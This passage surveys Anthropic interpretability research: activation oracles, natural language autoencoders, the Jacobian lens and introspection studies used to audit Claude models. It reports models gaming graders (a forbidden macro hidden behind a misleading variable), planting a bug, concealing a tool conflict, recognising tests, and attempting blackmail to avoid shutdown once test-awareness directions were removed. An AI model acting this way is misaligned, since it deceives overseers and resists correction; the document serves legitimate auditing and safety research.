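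The researchers tested oracles on four auditing tasks. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. According to Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tasks, even though they had been trained only on the original model, not on the version that gave hints.

An oracle is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the other model never inferred. A model's activations might encode several clues that a user is Irish without encoding that conclusion, and the oracle might infer it from the clues. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a similar problem on topics that Chinese models censor, where the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge. When a logic puzzle was missing information, the oracle couldn't identify what had confused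 the model. It did better at detecting subtle steering before the effects appeared in the text.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented it while in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one. The Jacobian lens lists single words for an activation, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes several sentences. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

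- *The activation verbalizer* turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector and contains a special token, whose embedding the researchers replace with the activation. It then writes four or five short passages, which the team calls an explanation.
- *The activation reconstructor* turns the explanation back into an activation, without seeing the original. It has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. A learned linear map, plus a constant, converts its state at the last token into the reconstruction.

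If h is the original activation, scaled to length one, V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor, training minimises:

*loss = average of |h − R(z)|², where z is an explanation written by V(h)*

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

*FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)*

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the NLA does no better than guessing the mean.

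The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it hasn't been trained to read activations in place of words, so the team starts with a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a model predicting the next token would probably be "thinking about". The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. Opus sees only the text, so its descriptions are guesses about what the activations contain. After the warm-up, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

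The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring each reconstruction closer to the original. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it outputs a choice of words, and a word can't be made slightly larger or smaller. It learns by reinforcement learning instead: it tries out explanations, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward is the reconstruction error with its sign reversed. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training compares their rewards. With invented numbers, this might look as follows:

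| Explanation | Error | Reward | Reward relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comic verse about a hungry rabbit | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Comic verse about an animal | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Instructions for cooking carrots | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Training would make the rabbit explanation more likely and the cooking one less likely. In practice, the team takes the logarithm of the error and adds a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it was after the warm-up.

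### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true text

The training objective measures only how accurately the vector is reconstructed, so the text can be unreadable or false as long as the reconstructor can use it. The two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm-up, the explanations became garbled even as the FVE rose. The verbalizer could also copy the text that produced the activation and leave the reconstructor to process it again. The limit of about 500 tokens prevents it from copying longer texts in full, but explanations sometimes quote the original.

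Readable text can also be false. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "French" for German text and "German" for French text. A reconstructor that had learned the swap would reconstruct the activations just as well, but every statement about the language would be wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general objection that a good reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

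Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a private code by rewording the explanations, reordering their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is fairly good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. The test can't rule out false statements in the explanations, because rewording or translating a statement doesn't change whether it is true.

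### Tasks with known answers

To see whether the explanations became more informative, the team trained NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The team then used the explanations for five tasks with known answers. In one, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks either the right option or a wrong one, and a grader has to tell from the explanation which kind of option the square marks.

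Scores rose over training for all three models, but some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification task. That NLA did best on four of the five tasks, although it had the lowest FVE. The team noted that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five. The results show that training makes explanations more informative, but not that an auditor needs an NLA to get the information.

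The team also tested whether the explanations were related to the model's behaviour. The explanations for Opus 4.6 at the end of a line about grabbing a carrot contained plans to rhyme with "rabbit", consistent with the team's earlier work on Haiku 3.5. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The poem then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

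That edit contained the word the researchers wanted, so it may have made "mouse" more likely in general. In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a rule that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation, and the resulting vector made odd answers more common. But the setup was fragile and didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiment links the activation to the choice, but don't think it shows that the activation is a belief about rewards.

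### Russian replies and an ignored tool

Anthropic used NLAs in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian started before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed it to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations kept mentioning the language of the eventual reply and hardly mentioned others.

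This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with responses left in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them. This is the most convincing case in the paper because the faulty examples exist whether or not the explanations are accurate.

In another case, researchers gave Opus a sum with the answer 491 and a code execution tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested it had worked out the sum before using the tool and returned to that answer. An attribution graph supported this, since a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". References to deception appeared only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers thought Opus had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

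The team also used NLAs on Claude Mythos Preview. During training, that model used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a variable indicating that it had used none. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead the grader, though the model's own output did not include this reasoning. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), NLAs have since become a common tool in audits before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one.

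### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues next used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't express. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model grade the explanation at each. If any of the 50 indicated that Opus recognised a test, they counted the whole transcript as aware. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the rates, and the paper supplies the one for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool:

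| Source of the transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |
| Internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |

The team treated the 4% as a noise floor. It comes from two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 Opus never mentioned a test. But with only two transcripts out of 50, the true floor could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% means little, though the 26% is much harder to explain as noise.

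Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the team changed conditions that should affect how often it does. Steering Opus towards representations of being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though some differences were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-sounding prompts would respond to the same changes, whether or not the model concludes that it is being tested.

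The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, Opus voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small part of a response that runs to thousands. The team therefore recommends using the rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

### An automated auditing benchmark

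The team then ran a complete audit of the model from the March 2025 exercise, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with various sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented flaws in reward models. The agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA but no training data, and less than 3% of the time without an NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools.

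NLAs also helped when the agent could search all of the training data, while SAEs helped in neither case. But the NLA did not help when the agent could search only the data from the model's first stage of training. That data included the made-up documents, and the agent often searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once. This matches the 2025 exercise, in which access to the right data mattered most.

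The SAE in this benchmark was trained only on general text. In earlier work, auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data, including the made-up documents, and failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. The NLA was also trained on general text, but it started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned the documents' contents. Auditors could start an NLA from any model whose weights they have, so this advantage is fair.

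Two choices probably favoured the NLA. The team trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model flaws. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual odd behaviours but never reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The team also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. Even so, without training data, the agent failed in at least 85% of its attempts.

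### Invented detail and cost

NLA explanations often contain claims about the original text that are plainly wrong. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA as 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for details. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. Removing a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The team therefore reads explanations for repeated themes and looks for support from other methods.

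These accuracy figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. No equivalent figure exists for claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most in an audit. Further training didn't make the checkable claims more accurate, and the writing got worse.

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so covering a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. The team considers it impractical to cover longer transcripts, and can't run NLAs on everything a model produces during training. For the NLA trained on Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

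### Tests since May 2026

The most worrying outside result concerns the warm-up. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained NLAs on the open model Qwen2.5-7B but had Claude supply false descriptions for one of them:

| Descriptions in the warm-up | Final FVE | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

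Both NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, so a high FVE is not evidence that the statements are true. Even in the ordinary NLA, reinforcement learning reduced the share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%. One likely reason is that most explanations end by quoting the last token correctly, even when the rest is invented. An NLA that learned to write only this last part reached an FVE of 0.67.

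Reinforcement learning did remove content that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every description, it disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. The experiments used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's setup, and the Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more true claims. But its FVE of 0.61 is lower than either FVE in those experiments, which is another sign that a higher FVE doesn't come with more true claims.

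Results from Chalnev's version of the method support the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this version's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Other results are more favourable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA still works after the model it reads has been lightly fine-tuned. They tested four models, and reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest. Auditors would therefore not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 models that had learned to conceal a word. The word appeared in the output of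 NLAs trained on the original models at 14–27% of positions.

Bazzani, an Anthropic Fellow, and Mossing, an Anthropic researcher, built tests that are closer to auditing. In one, the small open model Qwen3-8B had to guess when a piece of prose was written, a blogger's age group, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. The explanations therefore contained information that the model had but couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this advantage may shrink in stronger models.

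Another test involved determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the method raised scores on this test. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and others in which several techniques, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

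Every score rose in the first 100 training steps, but the scores for dating prose and for naming a plausible technique behind the answer to a maths problem later fell while reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer had apparently replaced facts that help an auditor with facts that help the reconstructor. To reduce invented detail, Bazzani and Mossing had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Using this reward throughout training mainly made the explanations vague, but using it for 50 steps at the end made them substantially more accurate.

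They also tried to reduce the compute needed by averaging activations over a stretch of text before verbalizing them. When a model had made up a result after a tool failed, averaging over stretches up to the length of the invented passage made signs of the invention easier to find. But averaging made a secret word harder to detect, because the word showed up mostly at the single token where the model's reply begins.

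## Introspection, emotion concepts and a global workspace in Claude, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the interpretability team also began studying whether Claude can describe its own activations without a second model to read them, and what it represents about itself and its situation. Claude 3.5 Haiku had earlier given a false account of how it added two numbers, which was a reason to doubt such self-reports.

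The debate over this work depends on the philosopher Ned Block's 1995 distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness, which Anthropic's invited commentators discuss in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, controlling action and reporting. A state, such as being in pain, is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The team's experiments concern access and don't test for experience, and philosophers disagree about whether access is enough for experience.

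### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A model can talk fluently about its thoughts because its training text is full of people doing so. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tried to separate this from real introspection by putting a known concept into a model's activations ("concept injection") and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

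*v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)*

Lindsey then added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model answered a different prompt. In that prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. If the model had mentioned the concept first, it could have inferred the injection from its own output, for example by noticing that it kept mentioning bread.

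Lindsey also wanted evidence that the model represents the thought as a thought, and isn't just more likely to say "bread". The yes-or-no question gives indirect evidence of this, because being more likely to say "bread" doesn't by itself lead the model to answer "yes". Lindsey did not find the representation itself.

The results below are for 50 random words, with each model tested at its best layer and injection strength.

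| Model | Correct reports | False alarms with nothing injected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Seven other production models | lower | 0 in 100 trials |
| Versions trained to avoid refusals | mixed | sometimes frequent |
| Base models, before post-training | no more than false alarms | fairly frequent |

With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, so the 20% success rate is well above chance. But Opus 4.1 still failed about four times in five under the best conditions. It also needed the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

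Lindsey checked whether the injection simply made the model more likely to answer yes by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Another prompt let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming to detect a thought. It still succeeded on 18% of trials.

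In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" to an unrelated sentence and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally apologised and said the answer was an accident. When Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations before the forced answer, the model more often said the answer was intentional and made up a reason for it. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations to decide whether an output was its own. This effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through Opus 4.1, while detecting injected thoughts worked best about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

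### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection result in large open models but found that the models often couldn't tell what had been injected and guessed common, concrete words instead. Lindsey had similarly found that Opus 4.1 sometimes detected random vectors, which have no known meaning, and named things like "mirror" or "Pennsylvania".

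This objection weakens the claim that models can read their own thoughts, but not the claim that they can notice a disturbance. Lindsey had already argued that noticing was the interesting part, because once a model reports detecting something, the injected vector pushes it towards the right word anyway, as in any steering experiment. The simplest mechanism for noticing that Lindsey could think of was a detector for activations that don't fit the context.

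A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* by Macar, Yang and colleagues, supports that idea. They found that detection relies on MLP computation spread over several directions, so a single direction that biases the model towards "yes" can't explain it. They also found no false alarms across a range of prompts. The ability comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but post-training also partly hides it. Ablating the directions that produce refusals improved detection by about 50%.

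### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 the team proposed that a small part of Claude's activations works like a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that many specialised brain processes run in parallel without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space of limited capacity that all of them can access. People can put conscious information into words, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activations that make a model more likely to say each word, now or later.

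They used a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in every number of the final layer for a tiny change in each number of an earlier layer. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect with its use in that prompt. In a question about legs, for example, the direction for "spider" might mainly promote "8". Averaging over many prompts should cancel most such effects and leave the tendency to say "spider":

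*J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards*

*lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(l) h))*

Here h_l(t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, U is the unembedding, and norm is the model's final normalisation. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the few tokens with the highest scores. The team averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, though ten texts were enough to beat older methods.

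The best-known older method, the logit lens, applies the output layer directly to a middle layer. This amounts to replacing J(l) with the identity matrix, and it assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which is roughly true only near the end of a model. On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars and answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers and fragments such as "vah" before that. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues still consider the logit lens very useful.

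Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. On the same prompt, it showed "red" from early on and missed Mars. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the commentaries, explains that a learned predictor includes whatever the model is likely to compute next. The Jacobian shows only what is already there, he says, because it measures the effect of a nudge too small to trigger that further computation.

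The lens gives one direction per token at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these directions can produce any activation. The team therefore defined the J-space as the activations that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can produce with positive weights. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. It carried meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers. After that, the lens mostly showed the next token.

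### Five properties of a workspace

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether these representations had five properties that researchers associate with conscious access. In many of the tests they swapped one concept for another:

*c = V⁺h*

*new h = h + V(swap(c) − c)*

The two columns of V are the lens directions for the two concepts, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The list c holds the amount of each concept in the activation. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

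When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. After they swapped soccer for rugby, the model said "Rugby". They also split ordinary concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part. Similarly, the injected thoughts that the model reported were mostly those with a J-space part.

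The model had some control over what it represented internally. When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". When told to ignore a concept, it represented the concept less than when told to think about it, but more than when nobody had mentioned it.

In a test of reasoning, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" made "spider" appear in the lens, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps changed the answer as predicted 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked only because the "spider"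 direction already contained some of the answer "8".

If many processes read from the same space, one swap should work for many questions. Replacing France with China changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer that fit the new concept ranked first only 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because Claude's representations of small numbers don't line up with single tokens.

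*Selectivity.* A workspace should handle flexible thinking and leave routine work to other processes. The test of this is the most striking experiment in the paper. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped Spanish for French while it read the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
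| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, the passage contained a French sentence, which the model noticed even after the swap. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all the tasks, so its presence doesn't show that the model is using it. The model must also represent the language somewhere else to go on writing Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

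The same division appeared in the line-breaking task the team had studied in 2025. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text and broke its lines at the usual width, no character counts appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When the model was asked how long a line was, the count did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

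### Removing most of the workspace

The swaps change one chosen concept at a time. For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any token the model was about to output, to avoid blocking the answer itself.

After the researchers removed directions, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text. When they removed directions over the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on summaries, translations and sonnets. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

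It isn't always obvious in advance which tasks will need the J-space. The team suggests that non-automatic tasks could be defined as those that need it, but that would make the finding that automatic tasks don't use the J-space true by definition. The Spanish and line-breaking experiments are better evidence because the researchers had predicted which tasks would change.

The same kind of removal also changed how Claude described experience. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 for its stream of consciousness, it normally used the language of feeling and sensation. With part of the J-space removed, it described its processing in a detached, mechanical way. Its description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news also became detached and mechanical. The J-space therefore supports rich descriptions of experience in general, and the result doesn't show that Claude has experiences.

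### Emotion concepts and the Assistant's point of view

In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. According to a summary by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a third person, or the Assistant, the character Claude plays in conversation. This is a good reason to describe the directions by their function rather than as feelings. A direction for fear that is active when someone in a story is afraid can influence what the model writes next, but its activity doesn't show that the model is afraid.

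The study also suggested that the Assistant is one character among many. The team got a somewhat different picture when it used the Jacobian lens to compare a finished model with its base version. Both read a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is" in the user's phrase "my pain is gone", the lens showed "pain" and "feels" in the base model, but "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the finished one. Post-training had apparently led the model to react as the Assistant while it was still reading the user's message.

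The finished model also seemed to register when it acted out of character. The researchers asked it to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced it to pick the one it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, though in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the forced choice. When told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, the model represented the bridge anyway, along with the word "damn". The team is more cautious about this case, because "damn" might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure to follow it.

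### Use in audits

Auditors can use the lens to look for information that is in a model's activations but absent from its output. This takes little compute: once the matrices exist, reading an activation requires one matrix multiplication per layer. The lens also avoids a risk of natural language autoencoders, which use a second model that can add false details.

In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated results about Anthropic. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, which it then ignored without comment. It had apparently taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads. Nanda was very impressed and would not have thought of this explanation. In another case, Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug, failed, and decided to plant one. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed course,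 and "fake" appeared before the model's text mentioned any deception.

The lens also detected the hidden objective of the model from the team's 2025 auditing exercise. It showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even to neutral questions such as 17 times 23. The words never appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens did not find them. Nanda warns that artificial training of this kind may leave a model constantly representing the topic it was trained on, which would make the objective easier to find than a naturally acquired one.

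The team also tested how recognising a test affects behaviour. In a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario":

| | Unaltered | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model says that it is being tested | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

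The 7% rate of blackmail is close to the largest effects in Anthropic's earlier steering experiments on the same model. Nanda objects that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write words such as "this is a test", and that leaving them out may change how it reasons. The objection can't explain the whole effect, because the unaltered model did not attempt blackmail even in the 29% of runs where it voiced no suspicion. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

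Finding nothing wrong in the J-space doesn't show that a model is safe. Claude can write Spanish without using the J-space, and well-practised bad behaviour might also bypass it.

### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses for speech, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks about it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues turned this prediction into a training method. They took partly finished tasks from 10,000 prompts, interrupted Haiku 4.5 at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku answered with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, in its context. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce only the answers, not the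 actions in the tasks.

Two tests measured the model's dishonesty without asking it to reflect. One used transcripts in which an agent had planted a bug and then had to report on its progress. The other gave the model a professional role with hidden instructions to mislead users. Scores run from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (fully dishonest).

| | Planted bug | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
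| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After training, ethics directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Before training, ethics directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens after training. On the first test, removing their directions undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model, which is good evidence that training worked through them. The result of the second test is less clear, because removing the directions made the untrained model more dishonest too. Nanda liked the method but thought several other theories of how models work could have inspired it, so its success is little evidence for this one.

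### Ignition, capacity and recurrence

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, called the work a landmark in consciousness research. They also listed ways the J-space differs from the brain's workspace, and the team ran new experiments in response to some of these differences.

The most important was ignition. When a faint image crosses the threshold of awareness, brain activity jumps suddenly into a sustained, widespread state. Near the threshold, the same image sometimes causes the jump and sometimes doesn't. Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that the draft showed no such all-or-nothing entry. The team then gave the model words that were mixtures of two countries:

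*input = (1 − α) · country B + α · country A*

In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as α rose from 0 to 1. From about the layer where the J-space begins onward, it stayed close to one country's activation and then flipped to the other's. This looks like ignition, although Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say it is unclear whether competition for the J-space is as sharp as in the brain.

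Capacity was another difference. About 25 lens directions are active at a time, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But several directions can belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at a time, and one or two in any one layer. When it read a list of animals, almost the whole category appeared, including animals it hadn't reached yet. They soon disappeared when the topic changed. Dehaene and Naccache concluded that the space holds a small number of coherent ideas, though its limits may not match the human ones.

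The brain also keeps a thought going through recurrent loops, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones. A transformer has no such loops while it processes a token. Its many layers may serve partly the same function, and it can write a result down and read it again at the next token. But it is inactive when nobody is using it. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so any sense of self would be very different from a human one.

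In their theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, so subjective experience is not a further question. They expect the feeling that something is left over to disappear as the mechanisms become clearer. On that view, Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness.

### From access to experience

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long wrote the second commentary for Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or matter morally. They consider the paper's findings the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from mechanistic interpretability, but remain highly uncertain whether the models have experiences.

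Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that are easily confused when people use the word "workspace". The first and weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. The second is that these representations form one connected stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effect it has. The third is that this stream is a workspace in the full sense of the theory, serving many separate specialised modules. They consider the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. The paper gives no evidence of separate modules, and nobody knows yet how information gets into the J-space.

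Even a full workspace might not be enough for experience. Global workspace theory explains what separates conscious from unconscious states in people, who are all alive and have bodies. If life or a body is also necessary, a theory based only on people could easily miss this requirement. Butlin and colleagues therefore only modestly raised their estimate of how likely language models are to have experiences.

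They see a similar gap between representing something as bad and feeling bad, though the "BUT" that appears when Claude argues against its own preference is striking. They think it matters morally whether models have states that feel good or bad, and that researchers can study this. They also mention the view that access could matter morally even without experience.

### A replication and a better lens

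Nanda's commentary, the third, is mostly about whether the results hold up. Working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 texts. The replication was partly successful:

- *Worked:* finding and swapping intermediate concepts in prompts in other languages, and finding the intended word behind a typo.
- *Weaker than in Claude:* changing the model's reports, controlling what it represents, and the division of its layers into bands.
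- *Failed:* the tests on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is less capable.

In the most informative case, the two-step questions, swaps changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If "France" and "Paris" have closely related directions, swapping France also changes Paris, and the result is little evidence of step-by-step reasoning. Claude did not show this pattern, so the evidence for reasoning in the J-space still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

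Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. Nanda expects the lens to be about as useful as sparse autoencoders, which is to say good for suggesting explanations but less good for confirming them. Nanda takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain, and the paper did not much change Nanda's view on whether models are conscious.

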